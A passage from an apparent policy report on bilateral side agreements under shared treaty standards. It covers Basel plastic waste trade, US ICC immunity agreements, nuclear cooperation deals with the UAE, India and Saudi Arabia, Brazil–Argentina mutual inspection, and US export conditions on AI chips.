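The best figures for the trade between the two countries are from the third quarter of 2020, just before the amendments took effect. Wallace reports them from US trade data compiled by The Last Beach Cleanup, an environmental group. The United States took almost 90% of Canada's plastic waste (apparently meaning its exports), in a trade of over 72 million pounds (about 33,000 tonnes). Canada imported 88 million pounds (about 40,000 tonnes) from the United States and was its largest customer. The arrangement therefore removed Basel's controls from Canada's most important route for plastic waste. These figures don't show whether the trade grew or shrank after the amendments took effect.

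GAIA reports that worldwide trade under the main customs code for plastic waste fell after the amendments. This does not show that the amendments caused the whole fall, or that less plastic crossed borders. Some of the decline could be relabelling, since GAIA also cites a 2023 analysis which found that up to 40% of the plastic waste trade may travel under other codes, such as those for textiles and paper.

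Enforcement records are patchy as well. Customs officers physically inspect only about 2% of sea containers, according to a UN estimate cited in a submission by the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA, 2026). The agency also analysed Dutch, Irish and British records of plastic waste shipments and found that 41% of the shipments were misdeclared and 56% lacked proper notification or the importing country's consent. These percentages seem to describe shipments that the authorities had already identified as illegal, so they are weak evidence of how common illegal shipments are. They do show that binding consent rules leave plenty of room for evasion, and that a stricter agreement between Canada and the United States would not have guaranteed good treatment of the waste.

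Better customs data on the two countries would still not settle the central question, because the main customs code covers both clean and contaminated bales. PVC is a partial exception, because it has its own code and always needs consent under Basel. Customs records also do not show what happened after delivery. Jan Dell, founder of The Last Beach Cleanup, said that the arrangement could let Canadian cement kilns keep importing American plastic to burn as fuel.

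Under Basel's ordinary procedure, the disposal company would have to report what it did with each controlled load, and these reports would show how much plastic the importing country recycled, burned or buried. The 2020 arrangement does not require such reports, although they could prove the two governments' claim that they manage the waste soundly.

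## The International Criminal Court and the United States' bilateral immunity agreements

The Basel Convention at least requires a side agreement to protect people as well as the treaty does, even if nobody checks. The Rome Statute of 1998, which created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes an exception for certain agreements without any such requirement. Between 2002 and 2005, the United States relied on that exception to get 100 countries to promise not to hand Americans over to the Court.

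The Court tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, but only if national authorities are unable or unwilling to. For most of these crimes, it can prosecute members' nationals wherever they acted, and anyone who acted on a member's territory. An American soldier accused of a war crime in a member country could therefore face trial in The Hague even though the United States never joined. The United States signed the Statute in 2000 but withdrew its signature in 2002, according to IBTimes UK's *US Rejects International Criminal Court Authority Over Americans* (2026).

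### The duty to surrender suspects

The Court has no police force and depends on its members to make arrests. Part 9 of the Statute obliges them to "cooperate fully" and to comply with requests for arrest and surrender. If a member wrongly refuses, the judges can make a formal finding to that effect and refer the matter to the Assembly of States Parties, where all the members meet.

Article 98(2) bars the Court from asking a state to surrender someone if the surrender would breach an international agreement under which "the consent of a sending State is required", unless the sending state consents. The term "sending state" is common in status of forces agreements, which settle who may prosecute foreign troops stationed in a host country.

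A state that promises one thing to a treaty's members and the opposite to a non-member normally has to break one of its promises. Article 98(2) prevents this when an agreement qualifies, because the Court cannot request the suspect's surrender and the member never has to refuse. A member whose agreement doesn't qualify must surrender the suspect or risk a finding of non-compliance. The article does not require members to notify anyone of their agreements or the sending state to put the suspect on trial.

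### A hundred signatures

The American agreements were short and broad. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Article 98 Agreements and Sanctions on U.S. Foreign Aid to Latin America* (2007), each government promised not to surrender the other's citizens to the Court unless both agreed in advance. The promise covered tourists and business travellers as well as soldiers. On 2 May 2005, Angola became the 100th country to sign. The State Department announced no further agreements, though it may have concluded a few more.

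The United States gained less than the total number of agreements suggests. It also approached countries outside the Court, which had no general duty to surrender anyone to it. Some governments that signed could not get their legislatures to ratify, according to an opening statement at a Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2006) hearing. In Latin America and the Caribbean, 13 of the 15 agreements were in force by March 2007, while Bolivia and Guatemala had signed but not ratified theirs.

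Congress backed the campaign with cuts in aid. On 1 July 2003, under the American Servicemembers' Protection Act of 2002, the US government stopped military aid to ICC members that had no immunity agreement. For the 2005 budget year, Congress added the Nethercutt Amendment, which blocked some economic aid to the same governments. Both laws exempted NATO members and other major allies, and the president could waive the cuts in the national interest.

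Twelve countries in the region became subject to the cuts. In 2003 they had received about $4.65 million for military training in the United States, enough for 771 officers and officials. The next year only Bolivia took part, under a temporary waiver. At least $42.6 million in economic aid was also at stake in 2004, including $11.4 million for Mexico and $10.5 million for Ecuador. These were small sums for the region, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the military cuts hit Bolivia, Ecuador and Peru hard.

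### What "sending State" means

The US government argued that Article 98(2) expressly allowed its agreements. The article refers to "international agreements" without limiting them to agreements about troops or agreements that existed when a state joined. Other articles in Part 9 support the view that it covers later agreements. Under Article 97, members must consult the Court about a "pre-existing treaty obligation", and Article 90 refers to an "existing" duty to extradite, so the drafters knew how to exclude later agreements but did not do so in Article 98(2).

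The State Department also maintained that the agreements reinforced the principle of complementarity, under which national courts come first. This argument is weaker, because the agreements could keep a suspect out of the Court's reach even if American prosecutors did nothing. The Statute, by contrast, lets the Court step in when a national investigation is a sham or never takes place.

The European Union took a narrower view in guiding principles adopted in September 2002. It accepted existing agreements, such as those on stationed troops, but held that ICC members would breach the Statute by signing the American draft. A new agreement would be acceptable only if it covered people a government had sent abroad, excluded nationals of ICC members and ensured that national courts dealt with suspected crimes. Many scholars also favoured a narrow reading. A commentary chapter on Article 98, *Part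 9 International Cooperation and Judicial Assistance*, traces the article to a debate over grounds for refusing surrender and discusses states that allow foreign troops to operate on their territory.

The word "sending" is the best evidence for the European view. The United States sends soldiers to a base in Honduras, but it does not send the tourists who visit the country. If the drafters had wanted to cover every citizen abroad, they could have written "state of nationality". The Statute's purpose also supports the European view. The Statute gives the Court jurisdiction over crimes that non-members' citizens commit on members' territory, but a member that made such an agreement with every non-member could never surrender those citizens without their governments' consent.

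Article 98(2) is probably best read as covering new agreements as well as old ones, but only for people on official business. If so, the American agreements were valid for soldiers and diplomats, but they also covered people the article doesn't. Private contractors working for the US military would be a borderline case.

No court has settled the question. The International Criminal Court came closest in March 2020, when its appeals judges authorised an investigation in Afghanistan that included alleged crimes by US forces. Afghanistan, an ICC member, had agreements with the United States, but the judges held that these did not prevent an investigation and could matter only later, if the Court asked for cooperation.

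### Who signed and who refused

The campaign gave political scientists an unusual chance to study how states behave when a powerful country asks them to go back on a commitment. In *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?*, Kelley (2007) compared states that signed with states that refused, among both members and non-members of the Court. Her sources include a chronology of governments' positions kept by a coalition of campaign groups, and World Bank indicators of government quality.

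Kelley found that American power and the threat of military sanctions explain some of the signatures but not the whole pattern. Many governments that refused to sign spoke of the Court's moral value, and those with a strong rule of law at home stressed the importance of keeping their word. She concludes that treaties both *screen* states, by attracting those that would have behaved well anyway, and *constrain* them, by making members less willing to do something they might otherwise have done.

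The figures for Latin America and the Caribbean show why these two effects are hard to separate. The table gives the number of countries listed by the Congressional Research Service as of March 2007.

| | Countries | Signed an agreement | Agreement in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC members | 22 | 10 | 9 |
| Non-members | 10 | 5 | 4 |

Members and non-members signed at similar rates, 45% and 50%, although only members stood to lose aid. If aid had been the only consideration, members should have signed more often, so something else discouraged them from signing. It could have been the commitment they made by joining, as Kelley argues, or the support for the Court that had led them to join. The table covers only 32 countries, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

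Nooruddin and Lockwood Payton (2010), in *Dynamics of influence in international politics*, treat the campaign as a case of economic sanctions and ask why some countries yielded even after ratifying the Statute. They point out that selection bias makes it hard to judge whether sanctions work. A government that expects to give in usually does so when threatened, so a study of imposed sanctions will mostly contain governments that resisted. The United States made its request to all countries, so researchers can also count those that gave in early.

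The case was still not a clean experiment. The United States exempted its closest allies and granted waivers to others, so the threat was not equally serious for every state. States with a strong rule of law also tend to be richer and less dependent on aid, and statistical controls can only partly separate the effect of rule of law from the effects of wealth and aid dependence. Signatures are also an imperfect measure. Bolivia signed an agreement but still lost its military aid because it never ratified it. Some governments tried to hide that they had signed. Botswana admitted signing only after days of denials, according to a 2003 *New African* report that Kelley cites.

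Individual countries had the same mixture of motives. Mexico ratified the Rome Statute in October 2005, knowing that it could lose aid, and a government spokesman said it would support the Court "whatever the cost". But the $11.4 million at stake was tiny for an economy of Mexico's size. Global Dispatches' *The Trump Administration Just Declared War on the International Criminal Court* reports that Latvia refused to sign an immunity agreement while its troops were serving alongside the Americans in Iraq. Principle may have played a part, but Latvia joined the EU in 2004, and the EU was warning future members not to sign.

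### Effects on the Court

There is no public record of the Court asking a member to surrender an American, so no agreement is known to have blocked a surrender. The Afghan investigation could have led to such a request, but in 2021 a new prosecutor, Karim Khan, prioritized alleged crimes by the Taliban and the local branch of Islamic State, according to Global Dispatches. The agreements may have made a case against Americans look less practical, but no public evidence shows that they influenced his decision.

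Even a valid agreement gives limited protection, because it restricts surrender by only one country. The Court can still investigate, issue a warrant and ask other members to make the arrest. An American wanted by the Court would be safer in Honduras, which had an agreement in force, than in Brazil, which had none.

The aid cuts also hurt the United States. In March 2006 Condoleezza Rice, then secretary of state, said that applying them to important military allies might be "sort of the same as shooting ourselves in the foot". General Bantz Craddock, who commanded US forces in Latin America, told senators that the loss of training was preventing long-term relationships with the region's future leaders. A congressman cited China's growing influence as a reason to change the policy.

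The United States then quickly dropped the restrictions. In October 2006 President George W. Bush waived those on training for 21 countries, and Congress ended that part of the ban two weeks later. In November he waived the economic restrictions for 14 countries. Congress repealed the remaining ban on military aid in January 2008. The agreements stayed in place, so a country that signed in 2003 to protect its military aid avoided less than five years of cuts but was still bound by its promise after the ban ended.

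The Court's membership grew despite the campaign, from 104 in March 2007 to 125 in November 2026, according to *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (2026), a Reuters report. PBS News' *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (2026) reports that a small but growing number of members have recently announced that they will leave. These departures are poor evidence of what the agreements did, because they come two decades later and during a new and much harsher American campaign.

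In the new campaign, the United States is trying to limit the Court's jurisdiction itself. On 9 October 2026 it announced sanctions on the whole Court. From 7 April 2027, these will punish companies and individuals that provide services to the Court. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) calls the six-month delay an ultimatum to the members to meet American demands. The US government wants the Court to prosecute only members' nationals. It probably wouldn't demand this if it thought the agreements already kept Americans safe, although it also objects to the arrest warrants for Israeli leaders.

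### Bargaining with one state at a time

The United States could offer each government a separate agreement that seemed sensible to sign, so it did not need the Court's member states to vote to exempt Americans from surrender to the Court. They never held such a vote, and a proposal to do so would probably have failed.

Suppose the Court has ten members, and each will lose US aid worth 5 if it refuses to sign an immunity agreement. Every agreement weakens the Court slightly, so each of the ten members loses 1. Signing therefore adds 1 to a government's losses but avoids a loss of 5, whatever the others do. But if all ten sign, each loses 10, twice what it would have lost if all had refused. The numbers are invented, and some governments valued their commitment to the Court far more highly than this, but the example shows how separate bargaining can lead states to accept terms they would reject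 as a group.

The agreements could also have affected how Article 98(2) is interpreted. The Vienna Convention allows interpreters to consider how the parties have applied a treaty, provided that their practice shows they agree on its meaning. If nearly every ICC member had signed, the United States could have argued that the members accepted its broad reading of the article. The EU's principles made that argument very hard to sustain, because a large group of members had objected in writing within months of the Court's creation. The principles also gave smaller countries a legal reason to refuse to sign, and gave those hoping to join the EU a political reason as well.

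Article 98(2) left more room for this than Basel's exception does. Canada had to claim that its plastics arrangement was as sound as the treaty, and others could compare the two texts. A government that signed an American agreement only had to claim that the agreement was of the right type. The Court could reject that claim only when it sought an arrest, and it has not yet had occasion to do so.

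Members are now under pressure to widen the exemption. In Justice in Conflict's *ICC member states must reject US terms to weaken the Court’s jurisdiction* (2026), Mark Kersten warned of growing signs that members were preparing to change the Statute. A few days later, diplomats told Reuters that there were no concrete plans to amend it, and that members were unlikely to agree to blanket immunity for non-members' nationals. One idea under discussion would exempt military personnel on international missions. Article 98(2) seems to have been written for troops, so this exemption would be much closer to its original purpose than the American agreements, which also cover tourists.

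This time the Court's members are trying to negotiate as a group. Reuters expected them to agree on who might lead talks with Washington at their annual meeting, which opened on 30 November. The United States is still approaching them separately. According to The Straits Times' *Trump administration launches effort to isolate International Criminal Court* (2026), a State Department official said in July that the United States was calling on countries that host American troops or rely on American protection to reject the Court's authority over US officials and soldiers. The official said countries that refused were likely to face more scrutiny.

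## Nuclear cooperation agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The harm from a side agreement on nuclear trade can be at least partly measured, because nuclear inspectors work with kilograms and deadlines. Members of the International Criminal Court had no agreed way to measure what they lost from an American immunity agreement.

The common treaty is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). It lets the five states that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other party promises never to acquire any, and the treaty recognises its right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

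### What every party accepts

Article III of the NPT sets the floor with two rules. First, each party without nuclear weapons must accept *safeguards* on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Safeguards are the records, measurements and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Second, no party may supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state without nuclear weapons, inside or outside the treaty, unless safeguards apply to the material.

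For two decades, many suppliers read the treaty's export rule as covering only what they sold. A buyer outside the treaty could therefore import one reactor under inspection and keep another closed to inspectors. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, despite having promised to use the reactor peacefully. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members and publishes guidelines on what they should sell and to whom. In 1992 the members agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to the five recognised nuclear powers and to states that had put all their nuclear material under safeguards. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the group changes them by consensus.

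American law adds a third layer. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires the United States to have a formal agreement with a country before American companies can export reactors or their critical components to it (Congressional Research Service, *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*). Foreign reactors that contain American technology may also need US consent. The Arms Control Association (2026), a campaign group, lists nine conditions that these "123 agreements" must meet. One lets the United States demand its material back if the partner tests a nuclear device, and another requires American consent before the partner enriches or reprocesses material obtained under the agreement.

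*Enrichment* raises the share of uranium-235, the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7% in nature to 3–5% in most reactor fuel and about 90% in a typical weapon. *Reprocessing* separates plutonium from used fuel. Both technologies can be used for a power programme or a bomb, and the NPT does not forbid either.

### Eight kilograms and one month

Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, inspectors aim to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material in time. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a first bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. The time limit depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into weapon parts.

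| Material | Significant quantity | Detection time |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Fresh uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium inside used fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

Inspectors can use these figures to work out how much checking is enough. Suppose a store holds 100 sealed cans with 1 kg of plutonium in each. Anyone who wants a significant quantity must empty eight. An inspector who opens 25 cans at random has about a 91% chance of finding at least one empty can, close to the 90% that the agency has traditionally sought for the most sensitive material. If two cans were enough for a bomb, the same inspection would have only a 44% chance of finding an empty one. Critics of the agency's figures worry about this lower chance of detection because the Nagasaki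 bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium and a modern design could use less.

The method is less reliable where material flows through pipes and tanks. A large reprocessing plant might separate 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. If its operators can measure that flow only to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Accounting alone could not rule out a diversion, though cameras and seals help. An agreement in which a state gives up reprocessing therefore removes one of the hardest activities to verify.

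Counting declared material does not reveal a secret plant. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a large undeclared weapons programme while its declared material was under safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. They can visit places with no declared nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops and uranium mines, and can ask to enter undeclared sites to resolve doubts. According to the Arms Control Association, 144 states and the European atomic energy community, Euratom, have such protocols in force.

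The NPT's minimum requirement is therefore the standard safeguards agreement, and the Additional Protocol goes beyond it. Much of the disagreement about nuclear side agreements arises because some people judge them against the standard agreement and others against the Protocol.

### The United Arab Emirates gives up enrichment

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) wanted nuclear power plants in a region where nuclear programmes cause alarm. It signed a US nuclear cooperation agreement, known as a 123 agreement, with the outgoing Bush administration on 15 January 2009 and a new version with the Obama administration on 21 May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*. The agreement took effect that December. Days later the UAE chose a South Korean consortium, whose design used American technology, to build its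 four reactors.

The UAE promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel on its territory, and to bring the Additional Protocol into force. The United States may end cooperation if the UAE breaks the promise. In exceptional circumstances it may also require the UAE to send plutonium and other weapon-usable material abroad. American officials came to call these terms the "gold standard".

Like a longer copyright term under the Berne Convention, the agreement added to the common standard without changing any other party's position. The UAE gave up a legal option to enrich uranium, but lost little in practice, since a country with four reactors can buy enriched fuel more cheaply than it can make it. Many developing countries regard enrichment as part of the right to peaceful nuclear energy. They have resisted making the UAE's terms a general rule because it would create another division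 among the treaty's members, between those that may make fuel and those that must buy it. Whether the agreement raised the standard therefore depends on whether one looks at the treaty's duties or its rights. It does fairly clearly reduce the risk of a bomb, because uranium enriched to 4% is far from usable in a weapon and a state without an enrichment plant cannot enrich it further.

Of the 26 American agreements in force, only those with the UAE and Taiwan meet the gold standard, according to *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* (Menton, 2026). Bahrain and Saudi Arabia had made similar preliminary pledges in 2008, as Arms Control Today reported the following year, so for a time it seemed the Gulf states might adopt the higher standard as a group.

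The UAE's negotiators secured protection in case a neighbour got better terms from the United States. An *equal-terms provision* in the UAE's agreement, modelled on one in the US–Egypt agreement of 1981, confirms that its terms will be no less favourable than those the United States gives any other state without nuclear weapons in the Middle East. If a neighbour gets a better deal, the United States must, at the UAE's request, provide the details and then hold talks about amending the UAE's agreement to restore equality. The provision does not automatically release the UAE from its existing terms, and an amendment that allowed enrichment would have to go through Congress.

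A clause that lets one country claim any looser terms later given to another can help preserve a standard. Suppose the United States would gain 10 from a deal that lets a second country enrich uranium, and that each country free to enrich adds risk equivalent to a loss of 6. Without the clause, the deal is worth making. With the clause, the first country can claim the same freedom, which would raise the loss to 12, and the deal is no longer worth making. But if the United States makes the deal anyway, perhaps because the sale is worth 15, the clause helps spread the lower standard to the first country.

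### India and the Suppliers Group exemption

India is the usual example of a country whose side agreement weakened a shared standard. Because it tested its first nuclear device after the treaty's cut-off date, it could join the NPT only by giving up its weapons, which it refused to do. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 guidelines, it could not buy reactors or fuel from the group's members except under some older contracts, and by the mid-2000s its power reactors were short of uranium.

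In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced a plan to end this isolation. It needed changes at several levels:

- In 2006 India divided its nuclear programme into a civilian part, which it would open to inspectors, and a military part, which it would not.
- Congress passed the Hyde Act in December 2006, which let the president exempt India from the requirement that a partner put all its nuclear material under safeguards.
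- The IAEA's board approved a special safeguards agreement for India's civilian facilities on 1 August 2008.
- On 6 September the Nuclear Suppliers Group, then 45 states, exempted India from its own rule on full safeguards.
- The United States and India signed their 123 agreement on 10 October.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's exemption for India allowed any member to sell it nuclear items for use in inspected civilian facilities. In return, India restated several commitments, including a voluntary halt to nuclear tests, an Additional Protocol for its civilian programme, and a promise not to spread enrichment and reprocessing technology to states that lacked it. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last members to oppose the exemption.

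Supporters of the US-India nuclear deal pointed out that India agreed to place 14 of its 22 power reactors, counting those under construction, under permanent safeguards by 2014, and did so. India also promised to put any future civilian reactors under inspection. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, supported the deal, arguing that India was never going to join the treaty as a non-nuclear state, so the realistic alternative was no inspection. The deal also tied India to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export rules for the first time.

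The plan brought only eight additional reactors under inspection. The other six of the 14 were already inspected or would have been anyway, because their foreign suppliers had insisted on it. India kept a further eight reactors out of inspection, along with its fast breeder reactors, which can produce plutonium well suited to weapons. India alone decides whether a new reactor is civilian. The plutonium for its bombs had come mainly from two research reactors, Cirus and Dhruva. India did not open either to inspectors, though it shut Cirus down in 2010. According to the Arms Control Association, critics regard India's Additional Protocol as a weak version of the standard text.

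Inspectors can also establish less in a country that openly makes weapons. In the UAE, a missing 8 kg of plutonium would be a sign of a forbidden programme. In India, inspectors can confirm that imported fuel stays in civilian reactors, but not that the imports have no effect on the weapons programme. Suppose a country mines 300 tonnes of uranium a year and its civilian reactors need all of it. If it then imports 200 tonnes a year for those reactors, it can use 200 tonnes of its own for bombs without inspectors recording a diversion. Critics argued that suppliers would therefore be helping India to make weapons, which the treaty forbids. The United States replied that the trade was for peaceful use under safeguards, and that India had enough uranium for its weapons with or without imports. The second claim is plausible for a small arsenal, but it would be weaker if India wanted to expand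 its arsenal quickly.

Legally, the deal weakened shared standards only slightly, because the one rule it changed was never binding. That rule was the stricter condition in the guidelines, which NPT members had endorsed at a conference in 1995. The safeguards duty in Article III did not change for any party, and the deal met the trade rule's minimum because safeguards covered everything sold.

The political case against the US-India deal is stronger. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa had accepted full inspections in the early 1990s, and access to nuclear trade was part of the reward. India received much of that access while keeping its nuclear weapons. Pakistan asked for the same treatment and the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not grant it, but China went on to build at least four more power reactors there. China defended the first two of these as part of an arrangement that predated its membership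 in the group. It might have built all of them without the Indian precedent, but the precedent certainly made it harder for the United States to object.

The procedure was still better than in the campaign for immunity from the International Criminal Court, because the United States could not secure the exemption through separate deals with individual suppliers. A single refusal would have blocked it. The smaller states used that leverage to get India to restate its commitments publicly, and in 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group tightened its rules on exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology, requiring buyers to belong to the NPT. Most of the commercial benefits went to other countries. Bush's officials had predicted reactor sales, but according to the Arms Control Association, no American company has sold India a reactor since 2008, while Russia has continued to build them.

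### Saudi Arabia's agreement in December 2026

Saudi Arabia, a party to the NPT, has no power reactors but plans to build two large ones. It has said since 2023 that it wants the whole fuel cycle, including enrichment, and its crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, has said the country would build a bomb if Iran did. More than a decade of talks with the United States stalled over US demands that Saudi Arabia forgo enrichment and adopt the Additional Protocol, until the Trump administration dropped both.

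The US and Saudi energy ministers signed a 30-year agreement on 20 and 22 July 2026, and the administration sent it to Congress on 24 August. It had not taken effect by early December. The Times of Israel's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces US Senate vote amid Republican concerns* reports that it will take effect after 14 December unless both chambers pass a resolution to block it, which Trump could veto. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) also predicted that it would enter into force in December. Trump insists that Saudi Arabia must first recognise Israel by joining the Abraham Accords, but the agreement does not include this condition.

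**Enrichment.** The U.S.-Saudi agreement does not oblige the United States to supply enrichment technology, and Trump has said there will be no enrichment. But the two governments will spend two years jointly studying whether enrichment makes sense, and may then agree in writing to allow it, at first up to 5%. A further study could raise the limit to 20%. American centrifuge designs would stay secret, so one option under discussion is a "black box" plant that Americans would build and run in Saudi Arabia. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that if the joint study concludes against enrichment, Saudi Arabia would be free to pursue it alone or with another partner after ten years. Two classified side letters may contain the details.

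The 20% limit is less reassuring than it sounds because enriching uranium from 20% to 90% takes comparatively little extra work. In natural uranium, about one atom in 140 is uranium-235. At 5% enrichment it is one in 20, and at 20% it is one in five, so a plant that has reached 20% has already removed about 135 of the 139 other atoms for each atom of uranium-235.

Saudi Arabia has had a standard safeguards agreement since 2024, so it meets the treaty's minimum requirement for inspections. The United States negotiated a bilateral safeguards agreement in place of the Additional Protocol, and the IAEA would carry it out once its board approved it. Inspectors could visit "covered sites" at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they were already on site, and could take environmental samples. Saudi Arabia would have to describe each building where the two countries cooperate and submit a ten-year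 plan for its fuel-cycle work.

These powers resemble parts of the Additional Protocol, but they apply only where cooperation with the United States takes place. The Arms Control Association, which opposes the deal, points out that they would not cover a uranium mine run by Saudi Arabia alone. If a visit to a covered site left a question unresolved, the two governments would only have to consult the agency about what to do next. Inspectors would apparently have no right to enter an undeclared site elsewhere in the country, although providing such access is the main purpose of the Additional Protocol.

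The administration has played down how unusual this is. Menton reports that Chris Wright, the energy secretary, seemed to claim that only two of America's nuclear partners had accepted the Additional Protocol. In fact, all but Argentina and Brazil have accepted it. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, has called the inspection terms satisfactory. Nephew (2026) also took a more favourable view of the deal once its text was public, in *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought*.

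Supporters argue that Saudi Arabia could otherwise turn to China or Russia, which have different standards, and Saudi officials have long said the same, according to The Straits Times' *US announces nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia*. Inspectors would then have only the standard safeguards agreement, without the extra checks at covered sites. This is a fair argument for selling reactors but a much weaker one for enrichment, because neither country has supplied Saudi Arabia with that technology or, in Menton's account, shown much interest in transferring it to clients.

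| | UAE, 2009 | India, 2008 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position under the NPT | Party without weapons | Outside the treaty | Party without weapons |
| Enrichment at home | Given up | Continues | Possible after a joint study and written agreement |
| Inspections | All nuclear material, plus the Additional Protocol | Facilities that India lists as civilian | All nuclear material, plus extra checks at covered sites |
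| Compared with the NPT's floor | Above | The floor's duty does not bind India | Slightly above |
| Compared with the Suppliers Group's rules | Above | Needed an exemption | In doubt if enrichment technology is exported |

The doubt about the Suppliers Group comes from its 2011 rule on enrichment exports. Under this rule, the buyer should have an Additional Protocol or, "pending this", appropriate safeguards agreements with the IAEA, including a regional accounting arrangement approved by the agency's board. Saudi Arabia has refused the protocol. The United States could argue that its bilateral agreement qualifies as appropriate, but "pending" implies that the protocol is on its way. The Arms Control Association treats the deal as a departure from the guidelines and notes that the administration's public assessment does not discuss the problem. Unlike in 2008, the United States has not needed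 the group's consent so far, because the rule applies only to actual exports of the technology.

The agreement has more immediate effects on other governments. The UAE can now invoke its equal-terms provision, although the classified side letters could make it hard to learn what Saudi Arabia received. South Korea is already negotiating over its own enrichment programme, after Trump dropped American opposition in November 2025. Iran, which has long objected to restrictions that other states do not face, has a new reason to refuse the Additional Protocol and a long halt to enrichment. None of these governments has to follow the Saudi example, and some wanted enrichment before the deal. But the United States can no longer tell them, as it used to, that no country in the region would get better terms than the UAE.

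### Brazil and Argentina inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil, the two partners without an Additional Protocol, came to their position very differently. In the 1970s and 1980s, both had military governments for long periods, both developed enrichment outside international safeguards, and neither belonged to the NPT. After civilians returned to power, their presidents began visiting each other's nuclear sites, including the enrichment plants that had caused the most suspicion.

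In July 1991 Brazil and Argentina agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Inspectors from each country check the other's facilities, so each side sends experts who understand the technology and have a national interest in noticing anything odd.

Argentina and Brazil could still have agreed to overlook each other's secret nuclear activities. Outsiders had no way to rule this out until December 1991, when the two countries signed a four-party agreement with ABACC and the IAEA. The agreement took effect in 1994 and places all nuclear material in both countries under safeguards. ABACC keeps the accounts and carries out its own inspections. The IAEA checks ABACC's findings but must reach its own conclusions. The two agencies coordinate visits and share some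 equipment to avoid duplicating work.

If each agency had a 50% chance of detecting a diversion and worked separately, there would be a 75% chance that at least one would detect it. Shared instruments reduce that benefit because a faulty or compromised camera would mislead both agencies. The independent conclusion also prevents Argentina and Brazil from settling an awkward finding between themselves.

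The NPT allows this design because Article III lets states conclude safeguards agreements with the IAEA either individually or together with other states. Argentina and Brazil used the four-party agreement to meet the treaty's requirements when they joined, in 1995 and 1998 respectively. Their earlier bilateral arrangement made it easier to join the treaty, whereas India's agreement made it easier to stay outside.

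The safeguards system has also accommodated commercial secrets. In 2004 Brazil put panels around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, saying it wanted to protect their design, and the IAEA objected that its inspectors could not see enough. They agreed on a method that let inspectors verify the uranium going in and coming out without a full view of the machines. Critics thought this set a bad precedent for countries with more to hide. The compromise was probably adequate for checking declared uranium at Resende, but it gave inspectors less information for recognising similar machines elsewhere.

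Brazil in particular has argued that mutual inspection through ABACC, the agency it shares with Argentina, makes the Additional Protocol unnecessary. The Nuclear Suppliers Group worded its 2011 rule so that a regional arrangement could substitute for the protocol. ABACC does not give inspectors the protocol's wide access to undeclared places, so on this point Argentina and Brazil, despite their good record, have kept a lower standard than most countries accept. Brazil's planned nuclear-powered submarine will be a harder test. The four-party agreement permits special procedures for naval fuel, and ABACC and the IAEA have to devise them for a vessel that inspectors cannot board at will.

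As in this model, the IAEA would carry out checks under the Saudi agreement that two governments had negotiated. But the extra checks in Saudi Arabia would cover only the sites where Americans are involved, whereas the four-party agreement applies in full even to a facility that Brazil builds alone.

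## Bilateral compute agreements: the United States, the Gulf states and Pax Silica

A state that exports advanced chips can set conditions for its buyers, much as a state that exports reactors can attach conditions to the fuel. The NPT sets minimum conditions for nuclear exports, but no treaty does this for AI chips. The conditions on chip buyers come instead from American export law and from agreements between the United States and individual governments.

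Developers train the most capable models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. US export rules cover these chips even when they are made abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rules still apply after a foreign company builds the chips into a server. A government that wants a large data centre therefore usually needs Washington's permission, and will need it again to expand the site or replace outdated chips.

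Saudi Arabia shows how strong this hold can be. Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive* reports that Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, received approval to buy 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and expected to need 400,000 over four years. If Humain let chips reach China, the United States could refuse the other 365,000. That would be a much heavier penalty than the criticism Canada faced over its plastics arrangement.

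An exporter could use the same control over chip supply to promote model safety. If each of the 35,000 chips can perform 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed, together they would reach 10^26 FLOP, the testing threshold in the hypothetical AI convention, in about 37 days. The United States could require an independent test of any model trained with that much compute as a condition of supplying more chips.

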